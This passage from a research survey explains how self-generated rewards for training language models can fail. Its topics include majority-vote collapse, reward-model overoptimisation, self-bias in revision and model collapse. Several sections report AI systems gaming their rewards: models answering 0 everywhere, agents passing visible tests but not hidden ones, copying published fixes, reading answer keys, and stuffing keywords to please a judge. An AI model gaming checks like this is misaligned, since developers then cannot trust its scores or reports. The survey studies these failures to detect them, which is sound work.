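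| Samples | Majority vote | Sequence probability | Average log-probability | Negative entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five right | 1 | 0.12 | −0.11 | −0.33 | 0.51 |
| Two short and wrong | 0 | 0.33 | −0.22 | −0.50 | 0.22 |
| One repetitive and wrong | 0 | 0.05 | −0.01 | −0.06 | 1.61 |

Only the majority vote favours the right answer here. Sequence probability favours the short answers, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. GRPO would turn those rewards into weights of +1.68 for each short wrong answer and −0.44 for each right one. The other three rewards average over tokens, so they favour the sample that repeats itself.

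### Early gains

The best-known use of the majority-vote reward is test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which trains a model on the questions it has to answer, without giving it the correct answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites a TTRL result for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. The most frequent of the model's 64 answers was right on 66.4% of problems before training and 85.2% afterwards. After training, the accuracy of single answers also exceeded 66.4%, which could not have happened if training had only taught the model to give its original majority answer every time.

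*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared several rewards on the same 7,500 training problems. True labels raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B-Base on MATH-500 from 72.4% to 82.6%. Majority votes raised it to 79.8%, and self-certainty and entropy each raised it to 80.2%, so all three achieved roughly three quarters of the gain from true labels.

On GSM8K, the three intrinsic rewards raised the same model's score from 27.8% to between 80.7% and 89.8%. Much of this gain probably came from learning to present answers correctly, since a model that solves 72% of the harder MATH-500 problems should be able to solve more than 28% of GSM8K's grade-school problems.

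The gains also depend on the model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. Majority voting produced lasting gains only for Qwen2.5-Math, whose developers had trained it on an extra trillion tokens of mathematical text. Self-certainty eventually lowered performance in every setting. In the *Co-rewarding* comparison, however, majority voting raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score on MATH-500 from 39.2% to 46.8%, so the choice of training problems or the length of training probably matters too.

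### Why accuracy rises and then falls

He and colleagues argue that all these rewards sharpen the model's starting distribution. For majority voting, they prove that if the most frequent answer to a question never changes and each update makes it more probable, the model eventually gives that answer every time. As with other sharpening, this helps only when that answer is right.

Researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, rewarding answers that matched the majority of the model's own answers, and measured its accuracy on three sets of competition problems. Early on, this reward worked as well as one based on true labels, or better. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Changing the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty or number of samples affected when this happened, but performance eventually got worse under nearly every setting.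 Even with the most stable settings combined, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

The theorem doesn't explain this collapse. If the majority answer is right on 60% of questions and never changes, accuracy should settle at 60%, which is usually above the model's average for single answers. Accuracy can fall far below 60% only if majority answers change from right to wrong, and the theorem assumes they don't change.

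Calling the collapse "inevitable", as He and colleagues do, also goes further than their evidence. In their comparison of four models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned from examples of long reasoning, remained stable throughout training. Its majority-vote rewards matched those from an answer key more than 80% of the time. The match rate fell to nearly zero by step 200 for the related base model Qwen2.5-1.5B, and by step 40 for Llama-3.1-8B.

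How training failed depended on the reward. Sequence probability made answers too short, while average log-probability and entropy made the model repeat itself, as you would expect from the eight-sample example. Models trained with majority voting or self-certainty got worse more slowly. Self-certainty would also favour repetition in the simplified example, so you can't predict from the formula alone how quickly a model will exploit a reward.

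He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, with average log-probability as the reward. The model's greedy answer went from wrong to right on only two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training made the model more confident in the answer it already gave, as sharpening predicts.

The result of a further test is harder to explain by considering each question on its own. The model was trained separately on each of six problems for which its most confident sample was usually wrong. Its answers to two other problems, which were not in the training set, changed from wrong to right. Training on a wrong answer can therefore still improve a model's answers to other questions.

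### How a model can earn full reward by always answering 0

Policy collapse under majority voting can be as simple as a model answering 0 to every question. All its samples then agree and each earns a reward of 1, whereas only five of the eight samples earned that reward in the 17 × 24 example. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses this strategy to illustrate how a model could fool majority voting. Samuel's checkers program had a similar loophole, because a constant score satisfied its test.

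GRPO gets no training signal from equal rewards, so only something else, such as a KL penalty, can move the model out of this state and back towards sensible answers.

The *Co-rewarding* experiments show part of this. In one problem, the model had to write 3 + 1/(3 + 1/(3 + 1/3)) as a fraction in lowest terms, then add the numerator and denominator. A model trained on majority votes correctly found 109/33 and a sum of 142, then gave 0 as its final answer. During training, the accuracy of its majority answers fell to nearly zero. The published example doesn't show that it answered 0 to every question, but the model had clearly learned to agree on wrong answers. It could still do the arithmetic, so judging it only by its final answers would underestimate what it knew.

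Rahman and colleagues observed a similar collapse outside mathematics. When trained with majority voting on science questions, Qwen2.5-3B improved at first, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output.

### Why small datasets are safer

He and colleagues repeated their majority-vote training on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. The results for 32 and 512 problems held across all three random seeds.

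One proposed explanation is that a model can memorise answers to a few problems without changing its general behaviour. After 600 steps on 32 problems, its KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057, about half as much as with 512 problems. Another likely reason is that training runs out of signal, since the samples for the 32 problems soon agreed almost completely.

Training on small datasets did not harm the model, even when the majority votes were wrong. He et al. trained a model on 32 problems for which its majority answer was initially wrong. After 100 steps, the majority answer was still wrong on all 32, yet the model had improved on two separate sets of competition problems. They also trained a model on the 40 problems of a 2023 competition, without the answers, and its accuracy rose on those problems and on a different competition. They therefore recommend intrinsic rewards for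 adapting a model to a small set of questions, but not for large-scale training.

They also propose using collapse as a diagnostic. The "model collapse step" is the first training step at which the majority-vote reward matches the true reward on fewer than 1% of samples. Among seven models, those that collapsed later gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with true labels. Finding the collapse step for all seven models used 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training them with true labels.

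He and colleagues say that the test needs no true labels, but this is true only of the training, because someone needs an answer key to tell when the match falls below 1%. The evidence also comes from only seven models. Three collapsed between steps 14 and 22 and the other four between steps 112 and 195, so the test may be good at separating weak candidates from strong ones without being able to rank similar models.

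### When wrong votes cancel

Wilson and colleagues attribute the improvements on other questions to the way each update combines the effects of many questions on the same weights. In their measurements, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. The outcome therefore depends on whether the errors from different questions push the weights in the same direction.

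Each question's contribution is a gradient, the direction in which training on that question would move the weights. For a batch of questions, Wilson and colleagues split the majority-vote update into

G(vote) = (1 − s) · G(true) + E,

where G(true) is the update from true labels and E is at right angles to it. Shrinkage, s, is the share of the true update that is missing. Misdirection, R, is the length of E divided by the length of G(true). Shrinkage slows learning, whereas misdirection changes what the model learns.

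Suppose each of 100 questions contributes one unit in the same correct direction. The vote is wrong on 25 of them, and each wrong vote adds an error of length 5 at right angles to that direction. If the errors are also at right angles to each other, their sum has a length of 5 × √25 = 25, and the update is about 14 degrees off course. With 10,000 questions and the same share of wrong votes, the errors sum to a length of 250, compared with 10,000 correct units, and the update is only 1.4 degrees off. But if the errors all point in the same direction as each other, the update is 51 degrees off in both cases.

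The general formula is

R² = ε · (e/g)² · [1 + (εB − 1)ρ(e)] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ(g)].

B is the number of questions, ε is the share with wrong votes, and e and g are the typical lengths of a question's error and its true gradient. The error coherence, ρ(e), measures how closely errors align with each other across questions, and the other value of ρ measures the same for true gradients. If error coherence is zero and true gradients share a direction, misdirection disappears as the batch grows, however common wrong votes are, but if error coherence is above zero, some misdirection remains at any batch size.

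### What the gradients showed

Wilson and colleagues measured the gradients of five models before training. They compared the directions of updates by their cosine, which is 1 if two updates point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Even two updates based on true labels differ if they use different questions, so their cosine, in the first column below, is a realistic upper limit. The last column estimates the cosine between majority-vote and true-label updates without the noise from sampling questions. The estimate can be slightly above 1 because of sampling error.

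| Model | True labels compared with true labels | Votes compared with true labels | Estimated cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) |

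The majority-vote update therefore pointed in almost the same direction as the true one. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the errors were no more coherent than those from a random reward. In that model's first batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the whole update was still expected to make right answers more likely on 82% of them.

The main comparison excludes questions where the samples were all right or all wrong, because true labels produce no update from them. On the all-wrong questions, majority voting can only reward a mistake. When Wilson and colleagues included these questions for Qwen3-4B-Base, the estimated cosine was still 0.985, but misdirection rose from 0.43 to 0.75. Wrong votes in a batch of ordinary size can therefore do more harm than the table suggests.

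To separate the number of errors from their coherence, they corrupted true labels in two ways. One flipped labels at random. The other used a shared rule that marked the longest right answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers right. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the estimated cosines with the true update were:

| Share of labels flipped | Random flips | Flips by the shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
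| About 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| About 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

If 30% of labels flip at random, right answers earn 0.7 on average and wrong ones 0.3. The difference falls from 1 to 0.4, so the average update shrinks but keeps its direction. The estimated cosine between this update and the true one is 1.036. The measurement was too noisy to give a confidence interval, but the theoretical value is 1. If the errors instead follow the shared rule, they all favour shorter answers, so they add up. When 30% of labels are wrong in this way, the update points slightly away from the true one.

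This also helps explain why confidence rewards are riskier than votes. A model may sound confident in similar ways on many questions, but its wrong answers to different problems are usually unrelated. The estimated cosine for self-certainty was 0.902, or 0.969 after adjusting for answer length. For the two Llama models, the adjusted cosine was only 0.76 to 0.79.

Even majority voting was a less effective reward than true labels over a whole training run. After 20 steps, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base's single answers to MATH-500 problems had improved by 23.7 points when it was trained on majority votes and by 26.2 points when it was trained on true labels. But the accuracy of the majority answer among 64 attempts rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with true labels. Most of the benefit from voting thus came from sharpening, in which the model gives its existing majority answers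 more often, while training on true labels corrected many more of those answers.

Small errors may accumulate over many updates. Between steps 3 and 11, the errors from different steps were nearly unrelated, but their sum grew slightly faster than if their directions had been random. In a separate test at step 10, a larger batch did not close the gap, although individual runs varied enough to make that comparison uncertain.

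### Do the two explanations conflict?

The two explanations mostly cover different stages of training. Error cancellation explains why a model can improve early on, even on questions where its vote is wrong, while sharpening explains why single answers gain much more than majority answers. Wilson and colleagues trained for only 26 steps, using less than a quarter of their training problems, and did not study what happened when the model's uncertainty rose sharply after step 15. With the most stable settings that He and colleagues found, Qwen3-1.7B-Base went through its training set about four times before collapsing.

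The theorem by He and colleagues treats questions separately and assumes that the majority answer to each stays the same. But Wilson and colleagues found that, of 66 difficult test problems whose majority answer was wrong, 13 had a correct majority answer after 20 steps of majority-vote training, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. The six-problem experiment by He and colleagues supports this finding, so the question-by-question account is incomplete.

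Error coherence could explain how an early improvement turns into collapse. The effects of rewarding unrelated wrong answers mostly cancel out, but if the model starts answering 0 to many different questions, each wrong vote rewards that same habit, and the effects add up to make it more common. The *Co-rewarding* example fits this explanation, but none of these studies tested it directly by measuring error coherence throughout a run that collapsed.

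Wilson and colleagues also warn that errors may accumulate when a model trains repeatedly on the same questions, and suggest using fresh and varied ones. Yet He and colleagues trained on 32 problems 600 times each without collapse. Both can be right if training on a very small set effectively stops once the model's sampled answers agree. With several hundred problems, training may continue to change the model while repeating each problem often enough for errors to accumulate.

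Rahman and colleagues show that it is not enough for wrong labels to cancel out. They replaced some correct labels with the model's own most common wrong answers. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with up to 70% of labels corrupted, but Llama models got worse once half were wrong. The Llama models also more often reached right answers through reasoning that did not support them. A model also needs reasoning that works across questions, so that the signal that remains can reinforce it.

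### Can the loop be made more stable?

Zhang and colleagues propose three versions of Co-rewarding, designed to stop a model from setting its own target too directly. In the first, another model rephrases each question. The majority answer to one wording becomes the target for the other, so an answer that depends on the wording is less likely to earn a reward.

In the second version, a slowly changing copy of the model provides the majority answers. After each step, the program updates the copy's weights by

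new copy = α · old copy + (1 − α) · current model,

with α rising from 0.99 to 0.9999. The third version combines both ideas. The following results are for Qwen3-4B-Base after training on about 14,000 problems.

| Training | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 26.2% |
| Self-certainty | 68.4% | 44.8% |
| Entropy | 76.6% | 82.8% |
| Majority vote | 73.4% | 64.1% |
| Co-rewarding, rewritten questions | 73.8% | 75.9% |
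| Co-rewarding, slow copy | 77.8% | 91.9% |
| Co-rewarding, both | 79.2% | 90.5% |
| True labels | 83.6% | 85.1% |

The slow copy made a larger difference than rewriting the questions, which did not prevent collapse on this dataset by itself. A model can give the same wrong answer of 0 however a question is worded. Rewriting also relies on outside help, because the much larger Qwen3-32B wrote the new questions.

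Training with Co-rewarding beat training with true labels on GSM8K but not on MATH-500. On a harder competition set, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 17.7% with both methods and 24.6% with true labels. The GSM8K result is therefore weak evidence that agreement can replace true labels for difficult problems.

A slow copy can delay a bad habit but has no way to identify it as bad. With α = 0.9999, each step moves the copy only one ten-thousandth of the way towards the current model, so the copy may look stable for a long time. The published training curves cover only a few hundred steps, while the best majority-vote settings found by He and colleagues lasted about 1,000 steps.

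The copy has to change slowly enough not to adopt every temporary error, but fast enough to remain useful. Zhang and colleagues got worse results when they never updated it. Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the original model were nearly as accurate as current votes, but at step 20 they delivered only 63% of the true update, compared with 98% for current votes.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* proposes another safeguard, called CoVo, which checks whether the intermediate steps of a solution support its final answer. After each step, a program calculates which of the sampled answers the model now assigns the highest probability. Consistency is the share of steps after which the solution's own answer is the most likely, and volatility measures how late in the solution another answer is still the most likely. Solutions with high consistency and low volatility receive a higher reward.

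This could catch a model that reasons to 142 and then answers 0, as long as another sample answers 142. If every sample answers 0, there is no other answer to compare against, so consistency is perfect. CoVo adds a bonus for less predictable reasoning to keep the samples varied. With this method, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached 51.2% on MATH-500, close to the 51.8% it reached using GRPO with true labels. That result does not show how the method behaves after much longer training.

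A model's own votes can become a more useful source of reward if it first learns from outside examples with correct answers. Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Base on written-out reasoning for about 43,500 mathematics problems, after checking that the final answers were correct. Training with majority voting as the reward then improved the model's performance, and the gain was larger if the model had first trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Fine-tuning on final solutions without the reasoning did not work, even with the extra text.

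## Why can scores rise while quality falls?

In the majority-vote experiments that ended in collapse, the reward kept rising after accuracy had started to fall. This can happen with any imperfect score, because the highest-scoring outputs tend to include ones that the evaluator overrates. A measure becomes less reliable once someone tries to maximise it, a problem often called Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. Overoptimisation means pushing a score so far that true quality stops improving or gets worse.

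### What happens when you pick the highest score

Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent, and both are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The evaluator is therefore right on average. If a program keeps the answer with the highest score, the average results are:

| Answers to choose from | Gain in score | Gain in quality |
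|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

Only half of the gain is real, because quality accounts for only half of the variance in scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normal errors:

gain in quality = gain in score · Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)].

With an error variance of 4, the best of ten answers would gain 3.44 in score but only 0.69 in quality.

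The more answers there are to choose from, the more the score overstates quality, just as Q-learning overestimates the value of the best of many actions. But quality still rises in every row of the table. Independent normal errors can remove most of the benefit of selection, but they can't make quality fall.

### Rare but very large errors

The result changes if very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose an answer scores 10. With the normal distributions above, a quality of 5 and an error of 5 is about 72 billion times as likely as a quality of 0 and an error of 10. But if quality stays normally distributed and the probability density of a large error x is proportional to 1/x³, a quality of 0 and an error of 10 is about 33,500 times as likely as a quality of 5 and an error of 5. An exceptionally high score then probably comes from an exceptionally large error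 on an ordinary answer.

Distributions like this are called heavy-tailed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail, selecting for increasingly high scores eventually returns average quality to where it started. If the errors have light enough tails and quality has no upper limit, the same selection can raise quality indefinitely.

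A KL penalty doesn't reliably prevent the first outcome. Suppose one in a million of the starting model's outputs gets a reward above 1,000 because of an error. Raising the frequency of those outputs to 1% adds at least 10 to the average reward, for a KL divergence of only about 0.08. If one output in a trillion gets a reward above 1,000,000 through error, raising that frequency to one in 100,000 adds another 10 or so, for a divergence of about 0.00015. The penalty depends on how much the policy changes, and a tiny change can raise the average reward substantially if the errors are large enough.

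This proves that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models and found that their rewards mostly looked light-tailed. Even when the researchers deliberately searched for high-scoring text, they found nothing extreme enough to exploit in this way. However, they warn that their reassuring result for light tails requires errors to be independent of quality, and real errors probably are not.

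Restricting scores to a range, such as 1 to 10, limits how large a scoring error can be, but a bad answer can still get a 10. It will then tie with the best answers and beat all the others.

### When the generator learns what the evaluator overrates

Picking the best of ten answers leaves the generator unchanged, but training on the scores makes it produce overrated answers more often. Suppose 1% of a model's outputs have some feature that adds 5 undeserved points to their score, and all outputs are otherwise equal. The ideal update with a KL penalty and β = 1 multiplies the probability of those outputs by e⁵, or about 148, before rescaling. Their share rises from 1% to 60% after one round and to 99.6% after a second. This can happen without the model understanding the evaluator or intending to deceive it.

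*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) describes a case in which scores rose while quality fell, with a small Qwen model as the judge. The trained models learned to write overlong replies, needlessly reaffirm details of the conversation and repeat recent turns. The researchers filtered out some of these habits and added a reward based on length, but others appeared. All of these habits worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been used in training, so they were at least partly specific to the original judge.

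The same thing can happen when only the prompt changes. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a program that automatically rewrote prompts found that the judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords. It then produced a prompt that put those words into every answer, which raised the score without adding meaning.

Developers can overfit the judge too. In the same study, developers adjusted a judge's instructions until its verdicts matched human labels 80% of the time on 15 code directories, but agreement was only 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories. They had picked the instructions that did best on a small sample, so part of the 80% agreement was luck, just as the highest score among ten answers is partly luck.

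### How much optimisation can a learned score take?

To find out when quality starts to fall, researchers need to know the true quality of many outputs, but human ratings are expensive. Gao and colleagues instead treated the scores from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true quality. They used its preferences to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised against those.

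True reward, as defined by the large model, first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curves that fitted best were

- best-of-n selection: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the reward model and the method. Suppose α is 0.8 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n selection. True reward then peaks at 0.8 when d is 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. With 60,000 answers, the largest number that Gao and colleagues tested, it would be down to 0.53.

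Normal errors alone cannot make quality fall as scores rise, so the main cause is thought to be outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher. Optimisation then produces answers so long that the extra length no longer helps.

Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but did not overoptimise more. The KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. Dropping the separate reward model doesn't remove the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods.

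In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. They treated the scores of a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true reward, and trained models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. The highest achievable true reward grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons.

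This growth is very slow because M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers and provide no information about any others. In the simplified theory, where quality is normally distributed, the maximum gain is therefore about what you would get by picking the best of 2M answers. This limit is about 3.8 standard deviations for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by less than 40%. The theory also suggests letting the KL divergence grow only with the logarithm of M, because a larger divergence risks overoptimisation.

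The general pattern held even when random noise had changed about a third of the labels. The exact formula is less certain, because for the smallest model with noiseless labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation and log M explained 99.0%.

Both of these reward-model studies used another model in place of human judgement, so neither measures how far that model's judgements differ from people's. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted a fixed model's answers instead of training a policy, so their generator could not adapt. Optimisation against a real evaluator could therefore go wrong sooner than their results suggest.

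An ordinary accuracy test also doesn't reliably predict how well an evaluator will hold up. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of reward models for reasoning, concludes that accuracy on prepared examples may not match usefulness in selection or training. An accuracy test uses a fixed set of answers, while optimisation steers the system towards answers that the evaluator misjudges.

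### Higher grades for worse essays

Pan, He and colleagues (2024) showed in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* that scores and quality can diverge even when no weights change. They started with 23 college application essays written by people. For five rounds, one copy of GPT-3.5 graded each essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and another copy rewrote it. They repeated the experiment with GPT-4. Three human annotators graded each version using the same criteria as the models, and no annotator saw two versions from the same sequence.

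GPT-3.5's grades for the original essays were close to the human grades. Over the rounds, its grades rose well above the human grades and stayed high, while the human grades fell in the last round. Both sets of grades for grammar and punctuation kept improving. The human grades for depth, detail and style levelled off after one round or eventually fell.

Pan and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 to grade each essay without the earlier drafts and comments, and these grades stayed close to the human ones. The model could therefore grade the essays reasonably well, but including the revision history made its grades too high.

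The divergence was clear when the writer and the judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it grew when both saw three rounds instead of one. When they saw different amounts of history, it was not statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both copies to misread the marking criteria in the same way. If so, hiding the earlier drafts from the judge is a simple precaution. But the experiment used only 23 original essays, so the effect may have persisted without reaching statistical significance.

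GPT-4's grades were also too high, but by less, and human grades rose across its later versions of the essay. Newer models may do better still, but the underlying problem remains. *COBALT* (2026) gave recent models feedback from incorrect tests while they were writing code. The models often followed this feedback and departed from what the task required, again without any change to their weights. This supports the general finding but doesn't replicate the essay experiment, because the fault was in the tests and not in a judge that shared the writer's history.

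### Why self-bias grows over rounds

*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) measured how far six models overrated their own work as they revised it. On translation, each model listed the errors in its output, which gave a score from −25 to 0, and then tried to correct them. It kept a revision only if it scored the new version higher. In the most direct test, a graduate student scored 50 Yoruba-to-English translations before revision and after ten rounds.

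| Model | Overrating before revision | Overrating after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 points | 14.6 points |
| Gemini | 9.6 points | 17.6 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 points | 21.9 points |

The student found no measurable improvement in the translations. In one example, the original sentence was about mice that used to be diabetic but no longer were. GPT-4's translation was about four non-diabetic rats that had developed diabetes. Two revisions changed little more than the opening words, from "At this point" to "Currently" and then "Presently". The score GPT-4 gave its translation rose from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human score was still −11.

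The bias could have grown even if the models didn't increasingly favour themselves. A rule that keeps a revision only when its score rises will also keep some revisions that the evaluator overrated by chance, so the overrating would grow even with an evaluator that was right on average. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern when a model chose the best of several translations. Llama-2-7B overrated a single translation by 8.8 points on average, but it overrated the one it chose from 32 by 20.9.

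Another of their experiments is harder to explain by selection. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini to reword another system's translations without trying to improve them. The rewording made the translations worse, according to an automatic comparison with reference translations. But all three models overrated the reworded versions more than the originals, although the experiment didn't use scores to choose between versions. This suggests that the models also overrate text in their own style.

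Revision made the translations more fluent and easier to understand, according to an automatic measure. But a fluent mistranslation may be more harmful than a clumsy one, because a reader has less reason to doubt it. Xu and colleagues also found that larger Llama-2 models had less self-bias, and that accurate feedback from outside the model reduced the bias and improved the translations.

### When code passes the wrong tests

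Running code gives a model outside information, but only about what the tests measure. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an early version of *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), studied agents that repeatedly change code to improve a test score. The agents could see a proxy score, but the researchers kept a more realistic measure private.

In 43 tasks from KernelBench, the agents had to speed up small programs that run on graphics processors. The proxy was the speed of each program by itself, and the private measure was the speed of training a whole model that used it. In the other ten tasks, from ALE-Bench, the agents had to improve algorithms for problems such as scheduling and packing. The proxy used a few of the test cases, and the private measure used the full set.

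Each agent made 100 rounds of changes. Zhao and colleagues counted a run as reward hacking if the proxy improved but the private measure did not. Across all versions of the agents, this happened in 73.8% of KernelBench runs and 46.8% of ALE-Bench runs. The rates for agents without any safeguard were:

| Model | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 55.7% |
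| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 33.3% |

This definition of reward hacking is very broad. It includes shortcuts that look deliberate, ordinary overfitting, and real improvements that happened not to help in a larger program. The figures therefore measure how often the proxy was misleading, not how often an agent cheated.

The share of tasks with a proxy gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points after ten steps and by 57.8 after 100. It is unclear exactly what these figures mean, because the abstract describes them as the rate of reward hacking, which is hard to reconcile with the 73.8% reported for KernelBench. But it makes sense that the gap would grow, because real improvements become harder to find as the search continues, while the proxy still rewards changes that bring no real improvement.

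Asking the agents to look for signs of reward hacking in their own work gave inconsistent results. On KernelBench, asking whenever the proxy score reached a new high reduced the rate of reward hacking from 78.5% to 59.1%. On ALE-Bench, it raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%. Asking after a random 15% of steps helped on KernelBench, but asking after 10% or 20% did not. There is no obvious reason why only 15% would help, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

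The final *SpecBench* study tested agents on 30 larger projects, from a parser to an operating system. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but their results on the hidden tests varied widely. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in project size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

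A score can be misleading even when the system takes no shortcut. Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision, using a well-known collection of test programs. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all the difference came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected. The tests used during development had checked only that valid programs worked, so the developers had no indication that the ability to reject invalid ones was missing.

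Some agents score well without doing the task. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a developer's report on its own models, describes agents that were asked to repair a bug and instead obtained a fix someone had already published. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports that runs in which an agent had read the answer key scored 100% on all six sets of tests, compared with 35.3% to 88.9% for clean runs. A sudden perfect score is therefore a good reason to investigate.

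Repeated selection on a score doesn't always increase reward hacking. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) followed a series of agents whose control programs had been rewritten repeatedly and selected by grade. On programming tasks not used in the selection, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% for the first agent to 39% and then 32% for later ones. A human-designed agent had a rate of 39%. The study doesn't identify which changes caused the drop, so it can't show that other systems would improve in the same way.

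### How repeated training loses rare cases

Training on generated data can damage a model even without a misleading score. In model collapse, models trained on the outputs of earlier models gradually lose diversity and accuracy. Rare cases usually disappear from their outputs first.

Suppose a dataset has 100 examples, one of which is a rare case. A model learns these frequencies perfectly and writes 100 new examples, which become the only training data for the next model. The chance that none of them is the rare case is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, no later model can learn the rare case, because it is no longer in the data.

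The rare case may also become more common by luck, and its average frequency over many repetitions of the experiment stays at 1%. But in each repetition, one kind of example eventually replaces all the others, and the chance that it is the rare one is only 1%. Diversity, measured as the chance that two randomly chosen examples differ, falls on average by 1% per round, to 37% of its original level after 100 rounds.

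Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made the problem widely known in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. Over several rounds, they trained each new version of a small language model on text written by the previous one, and found that later versions predicted real text less well. Keeping a tenth of the original data in each round greatly reduced the damage.

Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied the same year that developers usually keep their old data. They found that adding generated data to the real data, instead of replacing it, prevented collapse in their experiments. The resampling example shows why. If we keep every earlier batch of 100, each new batch makes up a smaller share of the total. Diversity then falls by only about 0.6% on average, however many rounds follow, and the original rare example always stays in the data.

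Keeping the old data prevents this kind of loss, but it doesn't correct mistakes in the new data. Verification can remove wrong outputs before training if the verifier is accurate. It can't bring back a rare case that the model no longer produces, and it may make rare cases disappear faster. If a verifier passes unusual correct answers half as often as common ones, a case that starts at 1% falls to roughly 0.5%, 0.25% and 0.13% over three rounds, even if every answer that passes is correct. This fits the loss of diversity that Song and colleagues found when an imperfect model filtered the answers.

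### How to detect each failure

In most of these cases, the score used for training or selection still looks good, so a developer needs a separate measurement to see the problem.

| Failure | Sign | Measurement needed |
|---|---|---|
| Selection of lucky errors | Chosen outputs do worse when scored again | A new score whose errors are independent of the first |
| Overoptimisation in training | The score rises while true quality levels off or falls | Human ratings or correct answers at several stages of training |
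| Divergence during refinement | The judge gives a text a higher grade when it has seen the earlier drafts | Grades from people who see only one version |
| Growing self-bias | The model's own scores move further above outside scores | Outside scores for the first and last versions |
| Exploited or incomplete tests | Visible tests pass but new ones fail, or scores suddenly become perfect | Hidden tests of realistic use, and a record of what the agent did |
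| Policy collapse | Different questions get the same answer | Accuracy, and the variety of answers across questions |
| Model collapse | Unusual outputs disappear while typical ones still look good | Frequency and accuracy of rare cases, compared with the original data |

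## What outside information keeps a loop on course?

Hidden tests, correct answers and human ratings can reveal that a loop has gone wrong. Developers can also build this information into the loop, as the reward or as a check before each update. Every external signal misses some kinds of error, so how much it helps depends on which errors it can detect.

### From formal proofs to human opinions

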